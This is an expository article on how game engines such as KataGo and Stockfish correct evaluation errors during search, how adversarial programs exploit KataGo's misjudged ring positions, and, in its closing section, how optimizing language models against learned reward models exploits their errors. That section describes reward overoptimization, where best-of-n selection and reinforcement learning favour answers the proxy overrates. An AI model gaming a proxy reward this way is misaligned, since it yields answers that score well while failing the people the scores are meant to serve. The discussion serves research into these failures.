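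KataGo and Stockfish now both correct their own evaluations during search, although KataGo averages scores with MCTS and Stockfish uses alpha-beta search. The correction also allows an exact result found in one line, such as a stalemate, to change the scores of similar positions in other lines.

### Subtree value bias correction

KataGo's notes on its methods call the first technique subtree value bias correction. It starts from the ordinary MCTS average, written in a slightly unusual way:

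V(n) = (E(n) + Σ V(c) × N(c)) / (1 + Σ N(c))

V(n) is the search's value for position n, and E(n) is the score of that position alone. The sums run over the positions c that the search has reached one move later, each with N(c) visits. All values are from the same player's point of view. In ordinary MCTS, E(n) is simply the network's score. KataGo replaces it with a corrected score as follows:

1. For every position with at least one examined successor, it calculates the observed error, which is the network's score minus the average value of the successors, Σ V(c) × N(c) / Σ N(c). The error is positive if the network rated the position higher than the deeper search did.
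2. It groups positions that arose from the same local sequence. Two positions belong together if the same player moved last, the last two moves were on the same points, and the 5×5 area around the last move looks the same. The stones in that area that the opponent could capture at once must also match, as must any point where the rules forbid an immediate recapture.
3. It averages the observed errors in each group. A position with m visits below it has a weight of m^0.8, so well-examined positions count for more.
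4. It subtracts 0.35 times the group's average error from the network's score of every position in the group, including positions the search has only just reached.

Suppose Black has a tactic in one corner that looks good to the network but fails to a reply several moves later. Black can play it at once or after various exchanges elsewhere, so it turns up in many branches. The search has examined it in three of them so far:

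| Branch | Network's score | Average of later positions | Visits below | Observed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.40 | −0.20 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.40 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | +0.30 | +0.20 | 5 | 0.10 |

In the third branch, the search hasn't found the refutation yet. The three branches have weights of 69.3, 22.9 and 3.6, which gives an average error of 0.56 and a correction of 0.195. When the search reaches the tactic in a fourth branch and the network scores it at +0.25, KataGo subtracts the correction and records a value of about +0.05.

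If Black's best alternative in that branch is worth +0.10, a search with the correction rates the tactic lower from the start, while an ordinary search at first rates it higher. If the refutation takes 20 visits to find and later visits return −0.30, the tactic's average in the ordinary search stays above +0.10 for about 28 visits, even ignoring the exploration bonus. The ordinary search wastes visits this way in every branch where the tactic is possible.

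The correction has little direct effect on the first branch, where the position's own score is only one of 201 terms in the average. It matters most for positions that the search has barely examined, which make up most of the tree. KataGo updates a position's correction only when the search next visits it, so some corrections are slightly out of date.

Older Go programs also shared information between branches. One method, RAVE, counted a game's result toward a move's average even if the move was played later in that game. Such methods mostly stopped helping once programs had strong networks, because a network's evaluation of the whole board is much more accurate than a move's average result. KataGo's method keeps the network's evaluation and shares only the error between branches. The network can overrate the same corner tactic by a similar amount in two branches, even if Black is ahead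 in one and behind in the other.

The factor of 0.35 comes from testing. A full correction would probably be too large, since a 5×5 pattern often leaves out stones that matter. In a ladder, for example, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and a single stone on the far side can decide whether the group escapes.

KataGo's notes give the gain as 30 to 60 Elo rating points. A player with that advantage should score 54% to 59%. The project's release page, *New Neural Net Architecture!*, gives a somewhat lower range of 20 to 50 points for searches of several thousand visits.

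### Predicting the size of an error

The bias correction can adjust a score only after the search has examined a similar sequence. In 2021 KataGo added a method that works from the first visit. It uses an extra network output that predicts how far the network's score will differ from the results of later searches.

During training, KataGo records the value that its search gives each position in a game. It then compares the network's short-term value estimate for a position with a weighted average of the search values from that turn on:

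(1 − λ) × (V₀ + λV₁ + λ²V₂ + …)

V₀ is the search value on the current turn, V₁ the value on the next turn, and so on. On a full-size board λ is about 5/6, so the average covers roughly the next six turns. Suppose the network's estimate is +0.40, and the searches return +0.30, then +0.10, then −0.20 on every later turn. The weighted average is about −0.08, and the squared error is about 0.23. The extra output should learn to predict this squared error. This part of the training adjusts only the error prediction. If it could also change the value estimate, the network might learn values whose errors are easy to predict instead of accurate values.

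KataGo then weights each visit roughly in inverse proportion to the predicted error. Suppose one visit returns −0.10 with a predicted error of 0.05, and another returns +0.60 with a predicted error of 0.40. Their plain average is +0.25. With the weights, the first visit counts eight times as much as the second, and the average is −0.02. KataGo adds a small constant to every predicted error so that no single visit can dominate.

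The predicted error is low in calm positions and higher during fights. Shannon's test for quiet positions had the same purpose but only classified each position as quiet or not.

The weighting doesn't lower a move's score just because the score is uncertain. If every position after a move has a predicted error of 0.40, every visit's weight is reduced equally and the average stays the same. But the selection formula treats the move as if it had fewer visits, so its exploration bonus stays high and the search examines it more. A penalty on uncertain scores would instead steer the program away from such moves, and a later section discusses one for a drafting game.

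### Exploring more where values vary

A third method, variance-scaled exploration, appeared in KataGo together with the error prediction. It concerns c, the constant in the PUCT formula that sets the size of the exploration bonus. If two positions have identical search trees, except that all differences between values are twice as large in the second, the search will treat them the same way only if c is also twice as large in the second. A single constant therefore can't suit both a quiet opening and a fight that could decide the game.

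KataGo scales the exploration constant c at each position roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the values the search has returned through it. For positions with few visits, it mixes in a typical amount of variation. If c is 1.1 at a standard deviation of 0.20, it falls to about 0.28 in a calm position with a standard deviation of 0.05 and rises to 2.2 in a sharp one with 0.40. After 400 visits to the position, a move with a policy probability of 5% and nine visits has an exploration bonus of 0.03 in the calm position and 0.22 in the sharp one, so in the sharp position the search will keep returning to a move that looks considerably worse than the best one.

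With the same network, KataGo 1.9.0 was about 75 Elo points stronger than the previous version, which corresponds to a score of 61%. About 25 of those points came from changing the constant c, whose old value no longer suited the latest networks. Against the previous version with a well-tuned c, the two methods together gained about 50 points, or a score of 57%. KataGo gives no separate figure for each method.

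Růžička (2023), in *Utilizing Variance and Uncertainty in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tried to transfer variance scaling to CrazyAra, an MCTS engine for chess and crazyhouse, a variant in which players can return captured pieces to the board. The unmodified engine scored highest in every test. The version meant to copy KataGo's variance scaling did worst by far, with relative ratings between −217 and −1,079.

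Those very low ratings are probably due more to the implementation than to the idea. The copy multiplied the bonus by the standard deviation but set the variance of new moves to zero, which removed their bonus. KataGo avoids this by starting new moves at a typical variance. Even after a few visits, a common variance of 0.05 means a standard deviation of 0.22, so multiplying by it cuts the bonus by more than three-quarters unless c is raised to compensate.

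The better versions added the variance to the selection formula as a separate term. The best of them came close to the original at 200 visits per move but fell further behind at 400 and 800. Unlike the usual bonus, the added term doesn't shrink as a move is visited more, which may be why more search widened the gap. None of these versions closely copied KataGo's method, so it is unclear how well that method would work in chess.

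In June 2023 KataGo found another use for the predicted errors, which it calls an optimistic policy. It trains a second policy output mainly on positions where the player to move soon did much better than the network expected. It measures the surprise in units of the predicted error:

z = (later search value − predicted value) / √(predicted squared error)

The training weight of a position is about 1% at z = 0, 50% at z = 1.5, and 99% at z = 3. A similar term for the score in points can increase the weight, up to a total of 100%. During a game, the search uses this policy for both players, so it looks harder for the opponent's strong replies as well as its own strong moves. That should help expose overrated lines. KataGo's documentation reports a gain of 40 to 90 Elo points but describes the exact reason for it as unknown.

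### Correction history in Stockfish

Stockfish took its correction method from another chess engine, Caissa. Besides scoring the last position of a line, Stockfish's alpha-beta search evaluates positions higher in the tree to decide which branches to skip. A position's score before any search is called its static score. If that score is wrong, the engine may skip the line that would have exposed the mistake.

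Stockfish keeps a table with an entry for each pawn structure, according to *Introduce static evaluation correction history*, a change note republished on the website Next Chess Move. After searching a position, the program compares the result with the static score and moves the entry for that pawn structure up or down. Deeper searches have a larger effect. The program divides the entry by 32 and adds the result to the static score of every position with that pawn structure.

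Pawns move slowly, so thousands of positions in a search may share the same pawn structure. If the pawns are locked and the attacker's extra piece has no way through, the static score will probably be too high in most of those positions. The program ignores a position if a capture there scored well enough for the search to stop early, because the gain probably came from an unprotected piece and had little to do with the pawns.

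An entry of −640, for example, lowers the static score by 20 of Stockfish's internal units. The original version limited the correction to 32 units, roughly a tenth of a pawn. Entries therefore ranged from −1,024 to +1,024, and one search could change an entry by at most 512, so no single result could produce the full correction. Even the full correction would have left a fortress that was overrated by 1.5 pawns still overrated by about 1.4.

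Stockfish's developers accept a change only after it has played thousands of games against the existing version. They weigh the hypothesis that it gains nothing, or almost nothing, against the hypothesis that it gains a small amount. The test passes once the results are about nineteen times as likely under the second. Correction history passed two such tests:

| Thinking time | Games | Wins | Losses | Draws | Gain in Elo |
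|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 128,672 | 32,757 | 32,299 | 63,616 | +1.2 |
| Long | 97,422 | 24,626 | 24,178 | 48,618 | +1.6 |

Each estimate has a 95% margin of about one point. Both are probably slightly too high, because a test ends as soon as the results look good enough and the developers keep only changes that pass. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to program changes instead of moves.

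The gain is much smaller than KataGo's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Half of Stockfish's test games ended in draws, which keeps rating differences small, whereas draws are rare in Go.

Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240909-1543*, added another table based on the material on the board, again an idea from Caissa. Eight days later, Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, added three more from the engine Sirius, covering the major pieces (queens and rooks), the minor pieces (bishops and knights), and all pieces other than pawns. Novák (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250126-2141*, removed the major-piece table and slightly increased the weight of the others, and the program passed a test that checked for loss of strength.

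Stockfish also uses the measured error to decide where to search, much as KataGo uses variance. In futility pruning, an engine skips a position if its static score exceeds what the opponent would allow by a margin so large that further search seems pointless. Monroe (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20250105-2346*, made this margin depend on the correction history, so Stockfish prunes less readily where its static scores have proved unreliable. Detecting a gain of about 0.7 Elo points took 545,504 games at short thinking times.

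FauziAkram (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251005-0725*, gave upward and downward corrections different update sizes and gained about 1.1 points in each of two tests, with 408,418 games in total. Treating overestimates and underestimates differently seems sensible, since a search favors overrated positions and avoids underrated ones.

The largest measured gain came from sharing the tables. On a computer with many processor cores, Stockfish runs several searches of the same position in parallel, called threads. Each thread used to keep its own correction history, so one thread could go on overrating a pawn structure that another had already learned to mark down. In December 2025, anematode (2025), in *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042*, let the threads share a table, which Caissa had also done first. The test results convert to these gains:

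| Threads | Seconds per game + per move | Games | Gain in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 0.1 | 83,200 | +0.7 |
| 8 | 5 + 0.05 | 58,536 | +2.2 |
| 8 | 20 + 0.2 | 27,716 | +3.6 |
| 64 | 10 + 0.1 | 16,918 | +5.3 |
| 64 | 60 + 0.6 | 15,504 | +4.9 |
| 256 | 5 + 0.05 | 7,124 | +11.3 |

A single thread has no other thread to share with, and its gain of +0.7 is within the margin of error. The gain at 256 threads has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so the increase with the number of threads is real. Information about evaluation errors seems to help more when more of the search can use it. The engine PlentyChess also shares its correction histories between threads, according to a post by Coombs (2026) in *New engine releases & news H1 2026*.

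### Stockfish 18 and 19

The Stockfish team says that Stockfish 18, released in 2026, detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" because of correction history and other search refinements.

If some lines end in stalemate or another draw under the rules, the search score drops below the static score. Correction history then lowers the static scores of other positions with the same pawns, including those where the search can't yet see a draw. This plausibly makes the attacker more likely to choose a different plan before the position is locked.

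The Stockfish team gives no figures for fortresses, though, and the search wasn't the only thing that changed. Stockfish 18 has a new network with inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and the developers can now train networks on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero), an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo points over Stockfish 17 and won four times as many pairs of games as it lost. Correction history's share of that gain is unknown, but probably small judging by the individual tests.

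Stockfish 19, released on September 5, 2026 (VandeVondele, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*), gained up to 44 points over Stockfish 18. The Stockfish team highlights another new network and better training, and does not mention correction history. Stockfish still used correction history that May, when tobi437a (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260519-1642*, removed code left over from merging several of its tables into one.

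### When the deeper search is also wrong

All these methods assume that the deeper search is correct. Růžička, who planned to train an error prediction for CrazyAra against 400-visit searches but ran out of time, wrote that this assumption "obviously doesn't hold" but is a good approximation. It works for most tactics, because a few more moves usually settle them, but fails when the deeper search makes the same error.

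KataGo corrects its network's scores using search results that depend on the same network, so it can miss an error or make it larger. Suppose the network scores a position at +0.30 and the true value is 0. If the search below it also averages +0.30, the observed error is zero and KataGo makes no correction. If the search averages +0.50 because the network scores later positions even higher, the observed error is −0.20, and KataGo raises the score to +0.37, further from the true value. Stockfish's table has the same weakness. If an attacker can keep improving its pieces in front of a fortress without breaking through, the search score may rise above the static score, and the table will then raise the scores of similar positions.

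KataGo's other two methods can add to the problem. If later searches in the training games matched the network's evaluation, KataGo predicts a small error and gives each mistaken visit more weight. Values that are all wrong by the same amount also vary little, so KataGo lowers c, its exploration coefficient, and explores fewer alternatives.

A correction also can't help if the search never tries the refutation. KataGo's notes show a position where an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.008%. With the settings from the previous section, a search would need more than five million visits before trying such a move.

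lightvector (2021), in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, describes a remedy that works through training. lightvector is the username of David Wu, KataGo's author. About once a month, Wu adds game records from outside self-play, and KataGo plays training games from positions in them. If a move it had overlooked does well in those games, the network learns to consider it. But someone has to find the position first.

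## Errors that self-play leaves in place, 2022 to 2026

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to find such positions automatically. The program beat KataGo in 97% of games, at a setting where KataGo is much stronger than any person, by steering the game toward one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Yet the program loses to amateurs. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, roughly the level of a novice.

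KataGo had played about 57 million training games by then, but those games could correct only the errors they exposed. Self-play rarely exposes a mistake that both players share. If the network overrates the safety of a group of stones, the player who owns the group doesn't defend it and the opponent doesn't attack it. The group survives, so the game's result seems to confirm the network's evaluation.

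### The cyclic attack

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong. By normal standards this group is dead, because KataGo can capture it at any time.
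2. KataGo's stones gradually close into a ring around the small group.
3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures all of it, which decides the game.

For most of this time KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The small group appeared at move 20, and the attacker began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo could no longer recover.

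In such games KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the end, then collapses, often just one move before the capture. KataGo can overrate its position for a hundred plies or more, whereas AlphaGo's value network was wrong for about eight in game 4 against Lee Sedol.

The 99% estimate is correct for the move that saves the ring but badly wrong for most of the others. Because all these moves get nearly the same score, the scores do little to steer the search toward the right one. The same problem arose in the first section with the drawing move among thirty.

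Wang and colleagues confirmed that the ring itself causes the error. They took positions with a ring and changed the colour of one or two stones to break it. This didn't change the best moves, the safety of any group, or who was winning, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions very differently with and without the ring.

### How the attacker learned

The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its training resembled AlphaZero's, with three changes:

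- **Opponent.** The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games.
- **Search.** When the attacker looked ahead, it chose KataGo's replies with KataGo's own policy network. The search therefore looked for moves that work against KataGo, including moves that a good player would easily refute.
- **Difficulty.** The attacker started with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against the current KataGo. It therefore played early versions first and moved on each time it won often enough. Once it could beat the latest network without search, KataGo's search budget rose step by step to 131,072 visits.

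This took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo had trained on, and 14% of the computing power.

The attacker also learned from exact results, but its games kept reaching positions that KataGo misjudged. An earlier attacker is the clearest evidence that a network can learn to judge positions KataGo gets wrong. It won 98.8% of a sample of 250 games in which KataGo played without search. Just before the games ended, the attacker's value network estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% on average, while KataGo's network estimated KataGo's chance at above 99.5%.

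Unlike most of the failures in earlier sections, the cyclic attack depends on an opponent, who finds the error and sets up the position. KataGo's search then fails to reject the wrong scores. KataGo's moves help to build the ring, but such rings hardly ever matter without the attacker. In Berliner's bishop example, by contrast, the program's own search led it to a line with a wrong score.

### What more search corrects

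The earlier attacker exploited passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo was using, an area containing stones of both colours counts for neither player. The attacker left a few stray stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed with a predicted lead of about 135 points, the attacker passed too, and KataGo lost by about 86.

A very small search prevents this. With 32 visits or more, KataGo no longer fell for the trick, presumably because the exact result was only two passes away. Wang and colleagues also wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. Training a new attacker against this version produced the cyclic attack, which is much harder to stop with search:

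| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 4,096, with the passing rule | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures have margins of error of more than ten points, but the decline from 97% to 72% is clear. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. KataGo ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to reach that many visits, and this parallelism makes each visit somewhat less useful.

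The attacker's advantage shrank from about 620 rating points at 4,096 visits to about 160 at 10 million, or roughly 40 points each time the visits doubled. Extra search helps far more against ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues estimate that an earlier KataGo network gained about 834 points when its visits rose from 1,600 to 80,000, or nearly 150 per doubling.

KataGo might win more often because it builds fewer rings, rather than because it evaluates them better. Wang and colleagues therefore tested it on ten positions, each its last chance to win a game it had lost with 1,600 visits. It found a winning move in five positions with 50,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

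The attacker partly adapted to deeper search. In games that KataGo lost with 1,600 visits, its last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In games it lost with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4.

Wang and colleagues then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and had it search them with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. A search that considered three moves in each position would get about eighteen plies deep with a billion visits, deep enough to reach a typical capture, so a lack of depth alone is unlikely to be the problem. The search probably gives the attacker's key moves too few visits, while the network's high scores for other lines keep the average up. KataGo's in-search corrections can't help as long as positions deeper in the search get the same wrong score.

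### Three defences

In December 2022 David Wu added positions with rings of stones to KataGo's training, starting about one self-play game in 1,250 from such a position. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used just 32 visits per move. Exact game results can therefore correct this error once training games include positions with rings.

But the correction mainly covered the kinds of ring Wu had added. After further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of 400 games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

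Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others. They trained new attackers against each defended engine:

| Defended engine | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on added positions | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on added positions | 65,536 | 56% |
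| KataGo after nine rounds against new attackers | 4,096 | 59% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| Engine with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

By May 2024 KataGo had trained on added positions for well over a year, and they made up a few tenths of a percent of its starting positions. The new attacker, which used 9% as much computing power as KataGo, won with a larger, oblong ring. Another attacker found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 network to give away two stones for no reason, then used a rule against repeating positions to block the recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked less well against deeper search.

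Tseng and colleagues also alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. In each round, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, but the ninth attacker beat the final network with a smaller group inside the ring. The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. The original network won 66% of games against it when both used 4,096 visits.

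KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds its evaluation from small neighbouring areas of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained an engine with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 visits, the engine played at about the level of the best human players, but a retrained attacker still won 78% of games when the engine used 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had not been trained against this engine, won 2.5% of games when the engine used 512 visits.

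So the error can occur without convolution. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an engine that plays only against copies of itself may never explore certain positions. But they reached this conclusion by elimination and did not test an engine trained another way. A much larger transformer might also do better.

Defending against one fixed attacker took little computing power. Finding new attackers took eighteen times as much computing power as training KataGo against them, which limited how many kinds of ring the training could cover. The differences between these rings are minor to a person, and the same simple defence works against all of them, but KataGo's network apparently has to learn many of them separately.

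### Mistakes in solved endgames

An attacker looks for rare positions, so its win rate is a poor measure of how often KataGo errs elsewhere. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, measured how often it errs in Go endgames that a solver can work out exactly. In these positions, most of the board is settled and the remaining fights don't affect one another. The solver analyses each fight separately and combines the results, which lets it handle positions with more than 60 moves left.

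They began with 22 published problems in which White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play. They also used versions of these problems with clearer boundaries between the fights. From nine of those versions, the solver played perfect games, and every position along the way became a test. A fourth set consisted of simplified versions of one hard problem. KataGo's strong network chose a correct move this often:

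| Test set | Positions | Policy network alone | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Versions with clearer boundaries | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

KataGo, using 500 visits per move, then played matches against the solver. It kept the win in 90.8% of games from the perfect-game positions and in all games from the simplified ones. A player who chooses a correct move 98.3% of the time would get five or six in a row right about as often as KataGo kept the win from the perfect-game positions. A player with a small error rate per move can therefore lose a noticeable share of winning positions against an opponent that never errs.

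More search did not reliably help. When Husna and Müller raised the search limit from 100 to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, KataGo settled on a winning move after about 1,600 visits but switched to a losing move in longer searches. In another, nearly all visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move, and KataGo never gave the only winning move more than a 40% chance. KataGo's own search found and chose these overrated moves without an opponent steering it toward them.

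Many of the mistakes involved long, narrow areas where several moves had nearly equal values. KataGo often preferred a simple capture that was worth slightly less than the best move. In most games this difference doesn't change the winner, so training on the result can't correct the mistake.

Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo found the move with the largest local gain, in positions with only one such move. With 100 visits, it kept the win in 97.6% of these positions from the perfect games but found that move in only 85%. In the simplified problems, it kept the win every time and found the move in 73.8%. KataGo also learns to predict the final score, but that wasn't enough to teach it these small differences between moves' gains.

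### Contradictions between policy and value

The policy and value outputs of an AlphaZero network can also contradict each other. In many positions, the policy favours a move other than the one that leads to the position with the best value. The value output can generalize poorly even when the policy plays an optimal strategy. A likely reason is that few training games reach the positions that follow wrong moves.

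Suppose the policy gives move A a probability of 70% and move B 5%, while the value output scores A at +0.10 and B at +0.30. With the KataGo settings from an earlier section, the search will try B within a few dozen visits and switch to it if later positions also score +0.30. The switch improves on the policy's choice if the value output is right, but replaces a correct move with a worse one if the value output is wrong. Husna and Müller cite an earlier comparison of Lc0 with chess tablebases that found such cases, in which the network's policy favored the right move and a small search replaced it with a wrong one.

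One method of training the outputs to agree cut the contradictions by up to 76% and the average error of the value output by up to 55%. These best-case results suggest that some of the error comes from the standard training method rather than the network's limits.

### Small games with known answers

Kong and colleagues trained AlphaZero-style engines on Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough to solve. In Connect Four, players drop discs into columns and try to line up four. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. On each turn, a player picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left corner loses.

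For each setting, Kong and colleagues recorded 60 games that the trained engines played against themselves, from three separate training runs, and compared the moves with a solver's:

| Game | Moves matching the solver | Games without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 |

The Connect Four figure probably understates how well the engine played. The solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so a move that wins more slowly seems to count as a mistake, although the training doesn't reward speed. In Chomp, by contrast, every counted mistake turns a winning position into a losing one. On both rectangular boards, the engine made its first mistake on the opening move in all 60 games.

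The same method found the winning moves on 9×9 and 10×10 Chomp boards. On square boards, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and left column, then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other line. Rectangular boards have no comparably simple rule.

Kong and colleagues also looked for misleading game results. In Connect Four, the player to move was losing in 814 of the recorded positions but went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%). Training would have labelled those 117 positions as wins. On the 9×10 Chomp board, the player to move won from only 3.1% of lost positions.

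Chomp results may still be unreliable, because this count leaves out winning positions from which the player to move went on to lose. The 60 games contained 1,287 positions, of which 800 were winning for the player to move and 487 were losing. Since players alternate and Chomp has no draws, the eventual loser was to move in about half of all positions. The published counts therefore imply that the player to move went on to lose from between 18% and 25% of the 800 winning positions.

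Kong and colleagues then added the solver's moves to the policy's training. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the engine played all 60 games without a mistake, but it was right in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves, so it was less reliable outside its usual games. On the 9×10 board, it played 34 perfect games. In Connect Four, its match rate rose to 84.9%, but it still played no perfect games.

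Kong and colleagues showed that an engine can finish training with a wrong opening move that its own games never correct. They used engines far smaller than KataGo and did not vary the amount of search or the size of the network, so their experiment doesn't show how large the same errors would be in a stronger engine.

### Strength in ordinary play

The engines are still strong despite these errors. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500, more than 600 points above the best human player at the time, and so should score about 98% against that player. The estimate depends on a chain of comparisons between programs, but the margin is large.

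In July 2026 the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, beat KataGo 2–1 in a challenge match, according to 台灣大紀元's *圍棋第一人 申真諝2：1擊退AI* (2026). Professionals often receive a handicap against engines, so the score alone doesn't show that people now play as well as engines.

More search also lowered the win rate of every main attacker, by very different amounts. One attacker trained against the network from the nine-round defence won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Another beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. Users with enough computing power can therefore defend against some attacks by searching longer, but the strongest attacks still win about half their games.

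People can also use the cyclic attack. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on a public server. The co-author also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in August 2026 that people could now beat the strongest programs with deliberately chaotic play, even after giving them such a handicap.

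## Search against learned rewards in language models, 2022 to 2026

No rules score a language model's answer the way the rules of a game decide who won, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred one a higher score. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, that chance is about 73%.

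A reward model serves the same purpose as an evaluation function, and optimizing against it likewise exploits its errors. Its score is a proxy for answer quality, and the highest-scoring answers include those it overrates most.

### Three ways to optimize a reward

**Best-of-n sampling**, the simplest search method, is a one-ply search with n moves. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score.

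Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each round starts from the model the last round produced, so small changes can add up to a large one.

**Step-by-step search** scores unfinished answers. In beam search, the model writes several next steps, the program keeps the few with the highest scores, and the model continues from those. The scorer may be a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct, or a value network, which predicts whether the solution will end in a correct answer. Some programs use MCTS instead of beam search.

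Researchers measure how far optimization has moved a model from its starting behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, and researchers normally use this upper bound as its value. The bound is 1.4 for ten answers, 5.9 for a thousand and 10.0 for 60,000.

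### The first systematic measurement

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model against each small model and scored the results with the gold model.

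The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how fast overoptimization eats into the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

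The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero and the gain is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.15, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of d² = 4. Solving ln n − (n − 1)/n = 4 then gives n ≈ 147.

| Answers (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.50 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.57 |
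| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Ten answers per prompt give five-sixths of the possible gain, and using seven times as many answers as the peak requires reduces the gain only slightly. It would take 24 million answers per prompt to lose the whole gain.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, the peak is at d = 2.72 and the gain is 0.82. In the experiments, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

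Larger reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The true reward can fall, as it does in these curves, only if the reward model's errors get worse among unusual answers. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the optimizer's curse would make the chosen answer worse than its score indicates, but a higher score would still mean a higher true reward on average. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour long answers because the longer answers in its training data were better. Optimization can then produce answers far longer than any in that data.

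One prompt that Gao and colleagues used was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy reward model picked the correct answer, "A sponge", from ten answers, and the gold reward model scored it at 0.48. When there were a hundred answers, the proxy picked a sentence about tornadoes, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. When there were 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the correct answer. The gold model is also learned, so the experiment measures the gap between two reward models. Gao and colleagues note that it does not measure the further gap between what people label as better and what they want.

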